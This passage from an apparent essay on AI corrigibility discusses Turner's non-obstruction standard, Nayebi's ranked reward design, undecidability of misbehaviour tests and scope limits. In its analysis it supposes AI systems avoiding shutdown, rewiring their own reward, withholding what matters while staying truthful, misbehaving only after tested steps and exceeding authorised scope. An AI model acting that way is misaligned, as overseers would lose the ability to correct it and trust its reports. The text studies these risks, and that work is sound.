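This distinction makes the minimal standard easier to meet, since a system can make any honest mistake and still be corrigible. But avoiding those mistakes then depends on competence, which in this example includes knowing what the man considers wrong. The man also can't correct a theft he never discovers. Christiano's answer works only if the system knows enough to tell the man about what he would want to correct, and Dai thought that kind of judgment would get lost when people split up the task.

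### No worse off, whatever the goal

In 2020 Turner proposed a way to explain why corrigibility is worth having without first saying what people value. Take a set S of goals that people might have. For each goal P in S, let V(P, on) be how well people could achieve P with the AI system switched on, and V(P, off) how well they could achieve it with the system off. The system is non-obstructive if

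V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off) for every P in S.

In other words, whichever of these goals people turn out to have, switching on the system doesn't leave them less able to achieve it. Here are some invented scores for two systems. One turns everything into paperclips, and the other gives people money and then shuts itself off, which is one of Turner's examples:

| Goal | No AI system | Paperclip system | Money system |
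|---|---|---|---|
| Build a hospital | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Plant a forest | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Make paperclips | 5 | 100 | 8 |

The paperclip system obstructs everyone except people who want paperclips, while the money system obstructs nobody, even though it has no information about which goal they have. According to Turner, people want to be able to correct an AI system because this usually keeps their options open. But a correctable system can still obstruct people if it does damage before anyone can correct it.

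According to a published critique, this standard can forbid useful advice. Suppose people can't yet tell whether they want P or Q, and their present plan achieves 100 per cent of what is possible for Q but only 40 per cent for P. An AI system knows a plan that would achieve 99 per cent for Q and far more than 40 per cent for P. They would be glad to hear about it, but a strictly non-obstructive system could not tell them, because doing so would reduce the score for Q from 100 to 99.

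After discussing the problem with Turner, the critic thought that a small margin would deal with the likely cases. For example, the system might have to preserve at least 98 per cent of what people could otherwise achieve for each goal. But small losses add up if a city installs one system after another and compares each only with how things stood the day before. If each system takes the full 2 per cent, 35 of them leave people able to achieve less than half of what they could at the start. Turner suggested comparing each new system with the world of the early 21st century, which would prevent this because earlier losses would no longer lower the baseline.

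The scores also depend on how well people would pursue each goal. If the calculation assumes that they never make a serious mistake, a system can pass even if it leaves them in a position where any mistake would be disastrous. Turner answered that he had offered non-obstruction as a way to understand what people want from corrigibility, not as a rule for an AI system to follow.

Non-obstruction is useful for policies in H because it compares results and doesn't require anyone to understand the policy's reasoning. A policy could be far beyond human understanding and still leave people as able as before to build hospitals and plant forests. The difficulty is choosing S, since nobody can list a goal that nobody has thought of yet. A policy could therefore take away people's ability to pay attention to one another in a certain way without lowering any score.

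### Five rules in order of importance

Nayebi turns the narrower idea of corrigibility into a mathematical design. He first proves that no single reward can secure all five of the 2015 conditions in every environment of a certain kind. A system that maximises a single reward total will avoid shutdown whenever it expects more reward from continuing to run. It also has a reason to rewire itself if that would give it more reward than doing any task properly.

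His alternative gives the system five separate scores. In order of importance, they reward it for waiting for permission, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for breaking a safety rule.

Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score runs from −1 to 1. Waiting earns +1 for deference, while acting without permission earns −1, so waiting is ahead by 2 × 7 = 14 points. Acting can't gain anything on the switch, because acting without permission disables it. It could gain at most 8 points for truthfulness, 3 for avoiding side effects and 2 for the task, which is 13 in all, so the system always waits.

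A trained system would learn these scores only approximately, and Nayebi shows that the chance of breaking a rule grows in proportion to the errors. With the weights above, if the errors in the total score and in planning are each 0.01, the chance is at most about 12 per cent in a single round. The true chance could be much lower, but people would want a far better guarantee for a system that makes thousands of decisions.

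Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent. An assistant that always waits for permission can do harm if the human approves harmful plans, and one that ignores the human can do good. To guarantee that his design is beneficial on average, he assumes that shutdown does no harm on average and that the human is vigilant, meaning that she switches the assistant off whenever its plan is likely to be worse than shutdown, given what she has seen and what it has told her.

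Vigilance is the assumption most likely to fail in H. The woman may have all the relevant facts and still be unable to work out what they imply. The rule about truth requires the assistant's statements to be true, but it doesn't require the assistant to tell her everything that matters. The assistant can only use a fixed list of basic terms, so it can't warn her about a change the list has no word for. Nayebi describes the remaining work as the ordinary machine-learning problem of estimating the five scores accurately. That is too optimistic for the truthfulness score, since people can't label an undetectable theft as a theft.

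*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) finds a similar requirement in Philip Pettit's political philosophy. Pettit holds that people can control a power by contesting what it does only if they can tell when its interference is arbitrary. Residents who are free to object to the water policy don't have this kind of control if they can't recognise what they should object to. The paper also treats it as an open question whether a system that can resist correction can be made corrigible at all.

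People also can't rely on a general test for misbehaviour. Nayebi shows that no program can decide, for every AI system and environment, whether the system will ever break the rules. If such a test existed, one could take any computer program, build an agent that misbehaves only if that program finishes, and use the test to find out whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved that no general method can do this. Oversight by amplification or debate doesn't remove this limit. Nayebi finds the problem manageable if the test covers only a fixed number of steps, but a policy that misbehaves only after that many steps would pass.

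### Staying within bounds

A standard can also be clear but hard to meet. For example, a developer might test a new model before release and find that it doesn't reliably stay within the scope people have authorised.

A rule that a model must stay within the limits people set for it is simpler than any of Christiano's three demands, and the testers could recognise when the model broke it without a theory of human values. The failure would therefore count against the methods used to train and restrain the model. It wouldn't suggest that good behaviour had no meaning for the model, since testers could only find that it had broken the limits if those limits still applied.

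Passing such tests would leave the opposite problem, which is that a very capable policy can find harmful actions within its permitted scope. People set that scope in advance, using the concepts they already have. A water system with permission to treat water could add the compound that changes how people pay attention to one another and still be within its scope. To forbid this, the city would have to either ban every substance it doesn't understand, including ones that would save lives, or tell the policy which changes to people matter.
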